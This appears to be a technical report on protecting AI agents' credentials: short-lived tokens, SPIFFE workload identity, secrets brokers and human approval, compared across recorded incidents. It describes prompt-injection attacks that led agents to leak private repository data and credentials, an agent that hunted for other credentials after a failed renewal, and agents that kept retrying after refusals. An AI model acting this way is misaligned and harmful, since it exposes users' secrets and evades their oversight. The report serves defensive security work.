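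A failed renewal may be more dangerous with an agent than with a script. A script usually stops with an error, but an agent may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. A company that shortens its tokens' lifetimes should also keep other credentials out of the agent's reach and tell it to stop when a renewal fails.

Short-lived tokens can expire before a long task finishes. If a program uses one AWS role to take on another, AWS limits the second session to an hour, even if the administrator allows 12 hours for that role. A three-hour data export that loads its credentials only at the start would fail partway through, so the software has to request new ones as it runs.

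Shorter lifetimes can also leave people without a supported way to do their work. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that maintainers backed npm's reforms but worried about their automated builds. When the 90-day limit took effect, trusted publishing supported only two build services, GitHub Actions and GitLab. CircleCI was still working with GitHub to join, and its customers had to wait until April 2026. Even maintainers who had switched to trusted publishing kept a long-lived token, which could be stolen, to change the labels that mark the latest version. GitHub removed the need for that token only in September 2026 (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

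Many services do not issue short-lived tokens. Even within AWS, most but not all services accept temporary credentials. About half of the open-source MCP servers in the analysis cited earlier relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Ana's agent could use temporary credentials for cloud storage and one-hour tokens for the issue tracker, but it would still need the static key for the model and the database password, which has no expiry date.

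## Workload identity

Ana's company could move the database password and the model's API key off the refund agent's server and into a locked store. The agent would then need a credential to open the store, and anyone who stole that credential could open it too. Locking that credential away would require another one. A program needs a first credential before it can fetch the others, which is known as the bootstrap problem.

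A *workload identity* removes the need to store that first credential. A trusted system checks what a program is and where it runs, then issues an identity based on those facts. AWS can do this for its own servers, as described in the last section, because it runs the machines and can tell which one sent a request. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for doing the same across different clouds and a company's own machines. It defines a name for each program, a signed document that proves the name, and an interface through which the program collects the document.

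### From a running machine to an identity

SPIRE is the SPIFFE project's own implementation of the standard. It has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which would run as follows for the refund agent on AWS:

1. **Registration.** An administrator gives the agent a name, such as "spiffe://tickets.example/refund-agent". She also lists the properties a program must have to receive that name, such as the user account it runs under and the location of its program file.
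2. **Node attestation.** When the machine starts, the helper gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid, and then issues the helper an identity of its own.
3. **Preparation.** The server tells the helper which names belong on that machine. The helper requests a signed identity document for each one and keeps them ready.
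4. **Workload attestation.** The refund agent asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting any credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
5. **Issue.** The helper compares the properties with the administrator's list and hands over the matching document, in this case a short-lived certificate with a private key.
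6. **Use.** The agent connects to the company's refund service. Each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The refund service reads the agent's name and decides what that name may do.
7. **Renewal.** The helper gets a new certificate before the old one expires. According to the certificate company Evertrust, the program receives updates over the same local connection.

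The private key never crosses the network, so someone who copies the certificate cannot use it. SPIFFE documents have a second format, a signed token, which lacks this protection. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) classes these tokens as short-lived bearer credentials, so a thief could use one until it expired.

SPIRE solves the bootstrap problem by relying on AWS to identify the machine and on the operating system to identify the process. On machines without a platform like AWS, SPIRE can use a special chip or an existing certificate, or the administrator can install a join token, a secret that expires as soon as the helper has used it. A thief who used the token before the helper did would get the machine's identity, but the real helper would then fail to start, which should alert the administrator.

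The checks are only as strict as the administrator's list of required properties. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that, without narrow rules, any program on a checked machine can claim any identity registered for that machine. Administrators can prevent this by listing enough properties to single out one program. This is harder with a coding agent, which starts test suites and install scripts under its own user account. A rule based on the account alone would give all of them the agent's identity. A rule based on the program file helps less if the agent is a Python script, because the operating system reports the location of the Python interpreter, which other scripts also use.

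### Federation

SPIRE's identities work inside one company. Federation lets one organization accept identities that another has issued. A common use is a build job that needs to upload a finished program to a cloud provider:

1. An administrator adds a trust rule at the cloud provider. It names the build service as an issuer and describes the jobs that may have access. Nobody exchanges a secret, because the provider can download the build service's public keys.
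2. When a job starts, the build service signs a statement about it, including the repository and branch it came from.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
4. The provider checks the signature, the expiry time and the trust rule.
5. If everything matches, the provider returns a temporary token with the permissions the administrator chose.

npm's trusted publishing works this way, with npm in the place of the cloud provider.

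*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes the same exchange for platforms that host many AI agents. It is an early personal draft and does not represent the position of Anthropic, where Carleton works. The draft's sample statement names an issuer that belongs to one customer, a random-looking identifier for the agent, and the service intended to receive it. The statement also describes the agent as a "Support Triage Agent" with the role "responder" and expires five minutes after issue. The receiving service keeps its own list of what a responder may do.

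Under this proposal, a service accepts a new agent the first time it presents a statement, so nobody has to create a credential for it. To retire an agent, the platform simply stops signing statements for it. If access tokens last an hour, an agent retired just after receiving a five-minute statement could keep its access for at most 65 minutes. Ben's festival key still worked two years after the festival. The list of roles is the weak point, because if any employee can create an agent and label it a responder, every employee can obtain a responder's permissions.

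### A trust rule that is too loose

Suppose the ticket company's account on the build service is called "tickets-co", and an administrator wants only the main branch of its refund repository to have access to the cloud.

| Field in the statement | Too loose | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The build service | The build service |
| Intended recipient | Not checked | The cloud provider |
| Subject | Begins with "tickets-co" | Is exactly "tickets-co/refunds, branch main" |

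The loose rule works for the refund job, so no error reveals the mistake. But it also admits every other company repository and branch, including branches with unreviewed code. A stranger could even open an account called "tickets-co-test", run a job there and receive a token for the company's cloud. And because the rule doesn't check the intended recipient, any other service that receives a job's statement could pass it on to the cloud provider.

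Carleton's draft guards against these errors. It forbids services from matching patterns in an agent's identifier, so a rule about a single agent must use the whole identifier. It also requires platforms to use a separate issuer for each customer. Another customer's agents would then have a different issuer, so even a careless rule about subjects could admit only the company's own agents.

An exact match can still fail if someone else can take over the name, as happened with the npm flaw described in the last section. That flaw left more than 1,500 packages open to hijacking, which shows how many packages one weak rule can expose, but not how often administrators write weak rules themselves. Carleton's draft avoids name takeovers by requiring identifiers that the platform never reassigns.

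### Attacks from inside a trusted job

Even a correct trust rule cannot keep out an attacker whose code runs inside the trusted job. The TanStack attackers' code ran in the repository and workflow that npm was configured to trust, so a stricter rule about either would not have stopped them.

Tying a token to a private key would not have helped much either. Kasselman and colleagues describe several ways for a program to sign each request with a key, so that a copied token is useless on another machine. But code inside the job can send its requests from the job's own machine. Requiring a person to approve publication would have been a better safeguard, because that approval does not depend on the job's identity.

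Workload identity helps more against thieves who collect stored keys. *Agent Authenticator* attributes the spread of the Shai-Hulud worm to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. A project that had switched to trusted publishing and deleted its old tokens would have had none to steal. The same paper describes a 2026 attack in which an attacker used a pull request's title to hijack several coding agents on build servers and make them leak the repository's secrets. Workload identity would have left fewer secrets to leak, but the hijacked agents could still have used whatever access their identities gave them.

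### What an identity leaves out

An identity shows which program is running. For a backup script, that is nearly all the information a service needs, because the program determines what the script will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on who makes the request and what the agent has read.

If the company runs ten copies of the refund agent with the same properties, SPIRE gives all ten the same name, so the name can't be used to tell them apart. Agents that start other agents cause a similar problem. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Karthik Rampalli described agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so that every request appears to come from the first agent. Rampalli proposed recording each handover. Others at the meeting replied that existing methods could stop agents from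 sharing credentials in the first place.

Carleton points out that the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Partly for this reason, companies tend to give all their agents on a platform one shared credential, so they cannot tell afterwards which agent did what.

One agent can also serve many people. Suppose the refund agent answers questions in a chat channel. It may read orders, payments and staff schedules. Ana may read orders and payments, and her colleague Ben only orders. If a service looks only at the agent's identity, Ben can ask the agent for the schedules and get them. If A is the set of things the agent may read, and U₁ to Uₙ are the sets that the people in the channel may read, the agent can safely post only what belongs to

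A ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

With Ana and Ben in the channel, that leaves only orders. The rule is safe but inconvenient, because each new member can make the agent less useful to everyone else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, notes that OAuth was designed for one user at a time and that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a team.

An identity also does not cover an agent's instructions. A refund agent that reads a hostile bug report still has the same program file, user account and machine, so SPIRE will renew its certificate as usual.

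*Agent Authenticator* says that workload identity fits developers' laptops poorly and provides no way for a person to give approval. Ana's laptop has no cloud provider to identify it, and her agent runs under the same user account as her browser and every other program she starts.

### Naming the agent and the user together

Many agents now impersonate their users, as Ana's does on GitHub. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, so that a service can identify both the agent and the person it acts for.

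Kasselman and colleagues show how to do this with existing standards. When Ana connects the refund agent to the issue tracker, she logs in and approves the access, as in the OAuth exchange described earlier. The agent then proves its own identity to the authorization server with its SPIFFE document, instead of the stored password many programs would use. The server returns an access token with the agent's name in one field ("client_id") and Ana's in another ("sub"). The tracker must check both before it allows a request. If Ana leaves the company, the tracker can refuse requests made for her and still accept the agent's work for others. An administrator can also block a misbehaving agent without locking Ana out.

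The proposal also narrows what a token can do as a request passes between systems. Suppose the refund service uses several smaller programs to pay a customer back. If each passes on the agent's access token, a thief who finds it in one program's log can order a different refund. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token tied to one operation and its details. A thief who stole that token could not use it to change a €40 refund into a €4,000 one.

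For risky actions, the authorization server can ask the user directly for approval, for example through an app on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough, because the authorization server has no proof that the click happened. They also say that the language model must never have access to credentials. This stops a hostile instruction from making the model reveal a token, but the agent could still use the token for a harmful request that the user's permissions allow.

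South finds that OAuth already works well for agents that use one company's systems while the user is present. It works less well when an agent uses several companies' systems, continues after the user has left, or passes work to other agents. Asking users for more approvals would not easily solve this, because people who receive thousands of requests will start approving them without reading them.

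### The state of the standards in late 2026

None of these proposals is a finished standard. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along at the IETF. According to its official record, the workload identity working group, WIMSE, has adopted it and is continuing it under a new name. Adoption means the group will work on the text, but members may still disagree with parts of it. Kasselman and colleagues work for OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other technology companies, several of which sell identity products.

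Their main argument is that new protocols are mostly unnecessary. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman told a June meeting that AI is software and that "we are not starting from scratch". At the July meeting, several people supported this approach, but one objected that the draft confuses different definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. The second objection matters when an agent runs on another company's platform with only a client name and a password, because there may be no machine or process for Ana's company to check.

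The standards the draft builds on are also unfinished. In July, the group was still reviewing the format for workload credentials, which its authors hoped to finish before the next meeting. One of the chairs noted that three existing versions of workload federation differ, so a company that writes trust rules for one provider may need different rules for another. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Huawei, Ni and Liu, 2026), a separate proposal, would also give agents independent identities, but that version was due to expire on 1 September.

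In June, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, announced two working group drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers requests that a policy cannot yet allow. In the foundation's example, an agent tries to pay a supplier more than a set limit. The system replies that the payment needs approval, a manager approves it, and the system checks the policy again before releasing the money. This gives a refused agent an alternative to looking for another way in, which is what the PocketOS agent did. The other draft lets MCP tools specify which permissions a caller needs.

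The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to link an agent's identity to a person's, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can predict what it will need. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, named SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards a trial might use. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of those comments and still invites more. NIST plans a practical guide with tested examples, but companies cannot follow it yet.

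Vendors already sell products for the same purpose. Astrix, a security company, says its Agent Control Plane gives every agent short-lived credentials with narrow permissions only when the agent needs them. Those are the right aims, but Astrix doesn't report how well the product meets them. Short-lived credentials alone also would not separate the people who share an agent.

### Why static keys persist

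The best-known figures on how agents' tools authenticate also come from Astrix. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 GitHub repositories related to MCP and had a language model read each one's README, the introduction written for users. As cited earlier, the report found that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth.

The 8.5% figure for OAuth is uncertain because the model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers. OAuth's share would be 8.5% if none of those servers used it and about 35% if all of them did. Static keys were still clearly the usual choice. Among the servers whose credentials the model could classify, about 86% used static keys and 14% used OAuth.

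The sample is also smaller than the headline suggests. Skverer says that about 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, which would leave roughly 3,600. The search favoured popular projects, and the results date from October 2025. A README can mention a credential that the server does not need. The study did not count workload identity, and a server that uses OAuth may still keep a static password to identify itself.

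Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes tools for building APIs. About four in ten had not decided how to handle credentials and identity for agents. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about a third gave every agent its own identity. Only a quarter of the organizations had agents using their APIs in production, so many of the undecided may not have needed an answer yet.

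Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to give every agent its own identity, but 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. Pogorelec notes that the first group runs many more agents and includes more executives, who may not know what their teams do.

Some companies cannot avoid using API keys and passwords. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools ask for API keys because the services behind them do not support OAuth. Ana's company can give the refund agent a SPIFFE identity, but an older database that accepts only a username and password cannot check it. The company can still use the identity to control which program may fetch that password, which solves the bootstrap problem even though the password remains.

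## Secrets brokering

A *secrets broker* is a service that holds credentials and uses or issues them on an agent's behalf. The refund agent can authenticate to the broker with its workload identity, so it needs no stored credential to do so. Some brokers then give the agent a stored secret, some create a temporary one, and others keep the secret and add it to the agent's requests. This choice determines what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent.

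### Handing over a stored secret

A vault is an encrypted store that releases a secret to programs with permission to read it. Infisical's *Agent Vault* calls this the usual way to supply software with secrets over the past decade. (Infisical sells secrets management.)

Docker's *Managing Secrets* covers the same practice for Docker Agent, a program that runs AI agents. Suppose the ticket company keeps the model's API key in the password manager 1Password, and the agent's settings contain only a reference to that entry. Docker Agent uses the reference to get the real key, then passes it to the tool or model provider that needs it.

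The key is no longer in the project's files, so nobody can publish it by committing those files, and the company can replace it in one place. But a working copy exists wherever the agent runs, and other programs under the same user account can often read it. A hijacked agent can send the key to an attacker, who can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it.

### Creating a temporary credential

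HashiCorp's Vault can create a credential when a program asks for one. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* outlines the process, which would run as follows for the company's old database:

1. An administrator gives Vault a database login that can create and delete other users. She also defines a role that may only read orders.
2. The refund agent proves its identity to Vault and asks for that role.
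3. Vault creates a database user with a new password and attaches a lease, which sets how long the login lasts.
4. The agent logs in to the database with the new username and password.
5. The agent renews the lease if it needs more time. Otherwise Vault revokes the login.

Secrets brokering works with a database that accepts only usernames and passwords. A hijacked agent can still copy the temporary password the broker issues, and a thief who can reach the database can use it to read orders, but not change them, until the lease ends.

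When Vault manages database logins, its own login is the most dangerous one because it needs enough permission to manage the others. HashiCorp recommends creating a separate database user for Vault.

### Adding the secret to outgoing requests

An injecting proxy sits between the agent and the internet and adds credentials to requests as they leave. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* documents one for Managed Agents, a service that runs agents in isolated sandboxes. If the refund agent had to look up a payment at Stripe, the request would go like this:

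1. An administrator stores the Stripe key in a vault and names api.stripe.com as the only host that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets an environment variable containing a placeholder, a string that opens nothing.
3. The agent's script puts the placeholder in its request, where the key would normally go.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
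5. Stripe's answer comes back to the agent.

If the agent prints its environment variables, only the placeholder appears. If it sends the placeholder to an attacker's site, the proxy leaves it unchanged. OpenAI offers a nearly identical system for its hosted agents, and Docker has one for sandboxes on a developer's machine.

Web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy cannot insert anything into it. Infisical's open-source Agent Vault therefore uses its own certificate authority, which the administrator tells the agent's machine to trust. The proxy can then impersonate a service such as Stripe, decrypt the request, remove any credential the agent attached and add the correct one. It then forwards the request to the real service over a new encrypted connection. The administrator must also block every other route to the internet, because an agent can switch off the setting that directs its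 traffic through the proxy.

Placeholders do not work with every program. Anthropic warns that some programs check a key's format when they start, and that others use the key to compute a signature, as AWS requires. If a program exchanges its stored secret for a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. These proxies handle web requests, so the old database would still need a temporary login.

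Some credentials may stay within the agent's reach. Pluto Security found that any program in Anthropic's sandbox can read the token that identifies the session to the proxy. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a blog post by hi120ki, reports that the service embeds Git tokens in the sandbox's copy of a repository. The blogger concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials, but it may be able to read an embedded token.

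| What the broker does | Where the secret exists | Who can read it | What a hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over a stored secret | In the vault and with the agent | The agent, and often other programs under its account | Leak a secret that works until someone revokes it |
| Creates a temporary credential | With the agent, while the vault keeps an administrator's login | The same programs, but only the temporary credential | Leak a credential that works until its lease ends |
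| Adds the secret to requests | In the vault and the proxy | Whoever controls the vault or proxy | Make requests through the proxy, but not copy the secret |

### Leaks with and without a broker

Agents with access to secrets can easily be tricked into leaking them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. If the real keys had been kept off the machine and a proxy had injected them into requests, Claude would have had only a placeholder to send.

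*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) reports the only published experiment we found that compares leaks with and without a broker. Its broker makes web requests and runs commands on remote servers over SSH. The experiment used scripted prompts designed to make the agent reveal its credentials. Two systems that gave the agent its API key leaked the key in every trial, while CapSeal never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to each web request.

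Fixed scripts would produce rates of exactly 100% and 0%, so these rates confirm that the broker withholds the key but do not show how often a working agent would leak one. No system leaked its SSH key, with or without the broker. No system allowed a request outside its permitted scope either, so the experiment could not show whether the broker reduces misuse.

Other tests have no comparison group. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested the injecting proxy that their employer, Corvic, sells. The proxy passed all 16 security checks, including requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive. One permitted request failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service expected it elsewhere. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which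 had 12 API keys in its shell settings. The company designed a proxy to hold such keys, but Maiti does not report leak rates with and without it.

### Misuse through the broker

The main objection to brokers is that an attacker may not need the secret. Suppose an attacker writes a bug report that tricks the refund agent into refunding every order from one customer. The agent sends the requests, the proxy adds a valid key, and the payment service pays, even though nobody has stolen anything from the vault.

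Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Hardy's 1988 description of a privileged program that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and identifies an agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever outside text it last retrieved.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks an agent only to summarize invoices. One email contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that an email caused the request.

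Even Corvic's researchers expect their proxy to help little with over-privileged connections. Kenney and colleagues scored each risk by their own judgement on a 25-point scale. They expect the proxy to reduce the risk of pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the risk of over-privileged connections only from 20 to 15.

### Limiting destinations and tasks

A broker can refuse to use a credential outside a list of approved hosts. Models do not reliably make this check themselves. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that credential leaks to illegitimate destinations were a consistent problem, even when the user had not asked the agent to log in anywhere. Explicitly verifying the destination could improve security and help agents complete genuine tasks. A proxy makes the check outside the model, so a hostile prompt cannot override it. However, the company has to maintain the list.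 Maiti notes that developers need temporary exceptions and that the network addresses behind approved names keep changing.

Attackers can steal data even through an approved host. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. According to Anthropic, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was an approved host. Anthropic's new proxy rejects requests to Anthropic's servers that lack the session's own token. Agent Vault removes credentials that the agent attached, which should have a similar effect.

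Limiting each credential to one task further restricts what a hijacked agent can do. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that gives each sub-agent a token for its part of a job, and each handover can only reduce the token's permissions. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent had access to 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The size of that reduction depends on how many actions the simulation includes, so the more useful result is that the number of actions a sub-agent could access did not grow as the system grew. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

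Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so delay is not a serious problem. Predicting what each task will need is harder. A correct scope can also include the harmful action. For example, an agent that handles refunds needs permission to make them, though the broker could limit that permission to one order and its price.

### Asking a person

For consequential actions, the broker can wait for a person's approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts with 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. Others saw a prompt with the user's original restriction and a statement of what the action would do, linked to the earlier steps behind it. They approved 24% of the unsafe requests and took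 a median of 33 seconds. At 100 requests a day, reviewing would take about 55 minutes with the second prompt and 27 with the ordinary one.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain list of every earlier step reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The fuller prompt also reduced approval of safe requests from 92% to 86%. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than most users have.

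Standing rules reduce the number of prompts but may not improve the decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of these. People who could set rules in advance saw 11 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do.

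Frequent permission prompts can also tire people. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have been reasonable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Of 290 incident reports, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make the effects clear. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

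Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by letting it work freely inside a sandbox with firm limits. The ticket company could similarly have the broker allow refunds up to an order's price and require Ana's approval only for those above €200.

### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, the November 2026 paper cited earlier, combines hardware-held keys with human approval. It adapts the passkey, a login key that a person's phone or computer uses without revealing it. If Ana's agent had to publish a software package, the process would be:

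1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key in the computer's secure hardware for this agent and this registry only.
2. Ana uses her own passkey to sign a mandate. It lists the services and actions she allows, the expiry date and the actions that need fresh approval.
3. The agent asks to publish. The software that runs the agent reports which site it is connected to, so a hijacked model cannot obtain a signature for a false destination.
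4. The authenticator checks the mandate and sends a summary to Ana's phone. Her approval covers that one action.
5. The authenticator signs the request. The registry checks the signature, the mandate and Ana's approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The authenticator also keeps a signed record of every request it allows or refuses. Each entry depends on the one before, so removing one leaves a detectable gap.

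The paper argues informally that the design would have blocked three of five recorded incidents and contained the other two, but its author has not built a full version and reports no measurements. Services would have to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, as other brokers do.

Secure hardware prevents a thief from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so malware running under Ana's account might get one. A hijacked agent could also misuse any permission in the mandate that doesn't require fresh approval. The paper acknowledges that approval fatigue needs testing, and Hossain's results suggest that some people would approve a malicious package.

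### The Smithery flaw and the value of one control point

A broker is a valuable target because it holds many secrets in one place. The Smithery flaw mentioned earlier shows the danger. Smithery hosts MCP servers and is not a broker, but its customers' API keys passed through its machines.

In June 2025, GitGuardian found that a setting in a submitted project could make Smithery's build system include files from outside that project. One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its servers. The build system used the token for container images, but anyone holding it could also run commands on the servers. The token covered 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. The researchers recorded traffic to one server and saw a customer's API key.

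GitGuardian demonstrated the method only on this server but says an attacker could have used it on the others. Smithery replaced the token the day after GitGuardian's report and finished the repair a day later. A token limited to container images would not have let its holder run those commands, so a broker's own credentials need narrow permissions too.

Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 disclosure by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. The company had detected unauthorized access to its applications' stored secrets and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

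A broker that prevents secrets from leaking separately could still be breached, exposing all of them at once, as in the earlier example of 1,000 credentials on one platform. It reduces the expected number of leaked secrets if its yearly chance of a complete breach is lower than each secret's yearly chance of leaking without it, however many secrets it holds. Neither chance is known for agents. Separate vaults for separate teams would limit the damage from a breach, provided one stolen login could not open them all.

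Secrets brokering lets a company replace a secret in one place. The machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 held each working secret in about eight places. How quickly a change takes effect depends on the product. Anthropic checks its vaults periodically during a session, so running agents pick up replacements and deletions. In OpenAI's system, existing sandboxes keep the old key. Deleting the stored copy doesn't revoke the key at its issuer or stop a running session, so an administrator dealing with a leaked key still has to do both.

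A broker can also log which agent used which credential, and when. Anthropic cautions that after a successful prompt injection, the log records only an authorized request that worked. Ana's company might not notice a fraudulent refund from the log alone, but if a customer or accountant reported one, an administrator could use the log to find the agent's other refunds from the same session.

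## Comparing the protections on recorded incidents

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works, workload identity removes the need to store one, and a secrets broker can keep credentials away from the agent. None of them does much to stop an agent from misusing permissions it is supposed to have.

The table assumes that a company sets up each protection correctly and uses it alone. Unless a cell mentions another kind, "broker" means an injecting proxy, which adds secrets to the agent's requests. The entries are inferences from how each protection works and from recorded cases, not results of a controlled comparison.

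| Failure | Short-lived tokens | Workload identity | Secrets broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key in public code | Shortens. The key expires, but outsiders can find it within minutes. | Prevents, if the service accepts it. There is no stored key to publish. | Prevents. The code contains only a placeholder. |
| A secret in the model's context | Shortens. Old conversations contain only expired tokens. | Shortens. A script can still print the temporary token it receives. | Prevents, unless a user pastes the secret in. |
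| Theft from a developer's machine | Shortens. Malware still gets the tokens that are valid that day. | Little effect on laptops, where programs share one user account. | Prevents copying, but malware may send requests through the broker. |
| A stolen refresh token | No effect. The thief uses it to get new access tokens. | Prevents use elsewhere, if the issuer also checks the program's identity. | Prevents theft from the agent, because the broker keeps the token. |
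| An orphaned account | Shortens. Old copies expire, but an abandoned program can keep renewing. | Shortens. No key is left over, but the trust rule stays until someone deletes it. | No effect alone. Its log shows disuse, but someone has to act on it. |
| Excess permissions | No effect. A five-minute token can delete a database. | No effect alone. A loose trust rule makes it worse. | Prevents some, if the broker issues permissions for each task. |
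| A hijacked agent acting within its rights | No effect. The token is valid. | No effect. It is the right program. | No effect, unless a person must approve the action. |
| A compromised central service | Shortens, unless the attacker controls the issuer. | Makes it worse. The signing server can issue any identity. | Makes it worse. One break-in can expose every secret. |

### The five cases in Agent Authenticator

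*Agent Authenticator*, the paper that proposes hardware-held keys for agents, identifies four classes of failure in five incidents:

- Exposed bearer secrets, which the agent and any program near it can read and anyone can use from anywhere.
- Controls inside the agent, which hostile text can disable once it has taken over the agent.
- Over-broad scope, where a credential permits more than the task needs and lasts longer.
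- Missing attribution, where a service cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's.

The paper's five cases were chosen to illustrate different failures and support an argument for a new design, so they do not show how common each failure is. At least two were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts. The paper does not give missing attribution as the root cause of any of the five. Better attribution would mostly have helped people work out afterwards what the agent had done.

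Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the first case, a May 2025 demonstration. The researchers posted an issue in a public repository for a Pacman game, and the issue contained instructions for agents. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it read the user's private repositories and published details from them, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, in a public pull request.

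A shorter token lifetime would have made no difference, because the agent used a valid token during an ordinary session. Workload identity would not have helped, because the right agent was calling, and neither would a broker, because nobody stole the token. A token with narrower permissions would have contained the attack. Ana's GitHub token covers one repository, so the same issue could not have led her agent to other private repositories.

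Invariant Labs, which sells agent security tools, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This limit is stricter than the mandate in *Agent Authenticator*, which lists the repositories an agent may use. If the list included both the public and the private repository, the mandate would allow the leak. A broker that sees every request could enforce the session rule, but the rule would also block jobs that need two repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it.

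The second case, Comment and Control, was also a demonstration. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University hijacked three agents that run in GitHub workflows. The workflows start automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue, so the agents read the hostile text without an employee asking them to. SecurityWeek reports that a crafted pull request title made Claude Code Security Review run commands, extract credentials and reveal them in a security finding or a log.

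An injecting proxy would have prevented the theft of any key it handled, because the agent would have had only a placeholder to reveal. GitHub's temporary job token might have expired before anyone copied it from a comment, but a static model key would have kept working. Even with both an injecting proxy and expiring credentials, a hijacked agent could have written a favourable review of malicious code.

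The third case covers several exploits in 2025 and 2026 against coding agents. Crafted branch names made agents leak tokens, settings files in repositories bypassed the prompts that ask users whether to trust a project, and attackers escaped the sandboxes that limit where agents can write. The safeguards ran inside the agents, where a repository's content could disable them. A broker would have protected the tokens only if it ran outside the agent's reach. If Ana ran one under her own user account, a hijacked agent might be able to edit the broker's list of approved hosts.

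In the fourth incident, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool. The malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help search for them. If the credentials had been short-lived tokens, fewer would still have worked when the attackers tried them. A broker would have replaced many of the stored keys with placeholders, although malware running under the developer's account might still have sent requests through the broker.

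*Agent Authenticator* predicts that its design would block the Nx theft because no credentials would be on disk to steal. This holds only if developers also move their own credentials off disk. A developer who gives her agent a hardware-held key but leaves her personal cloud password in a file would still lose the password.

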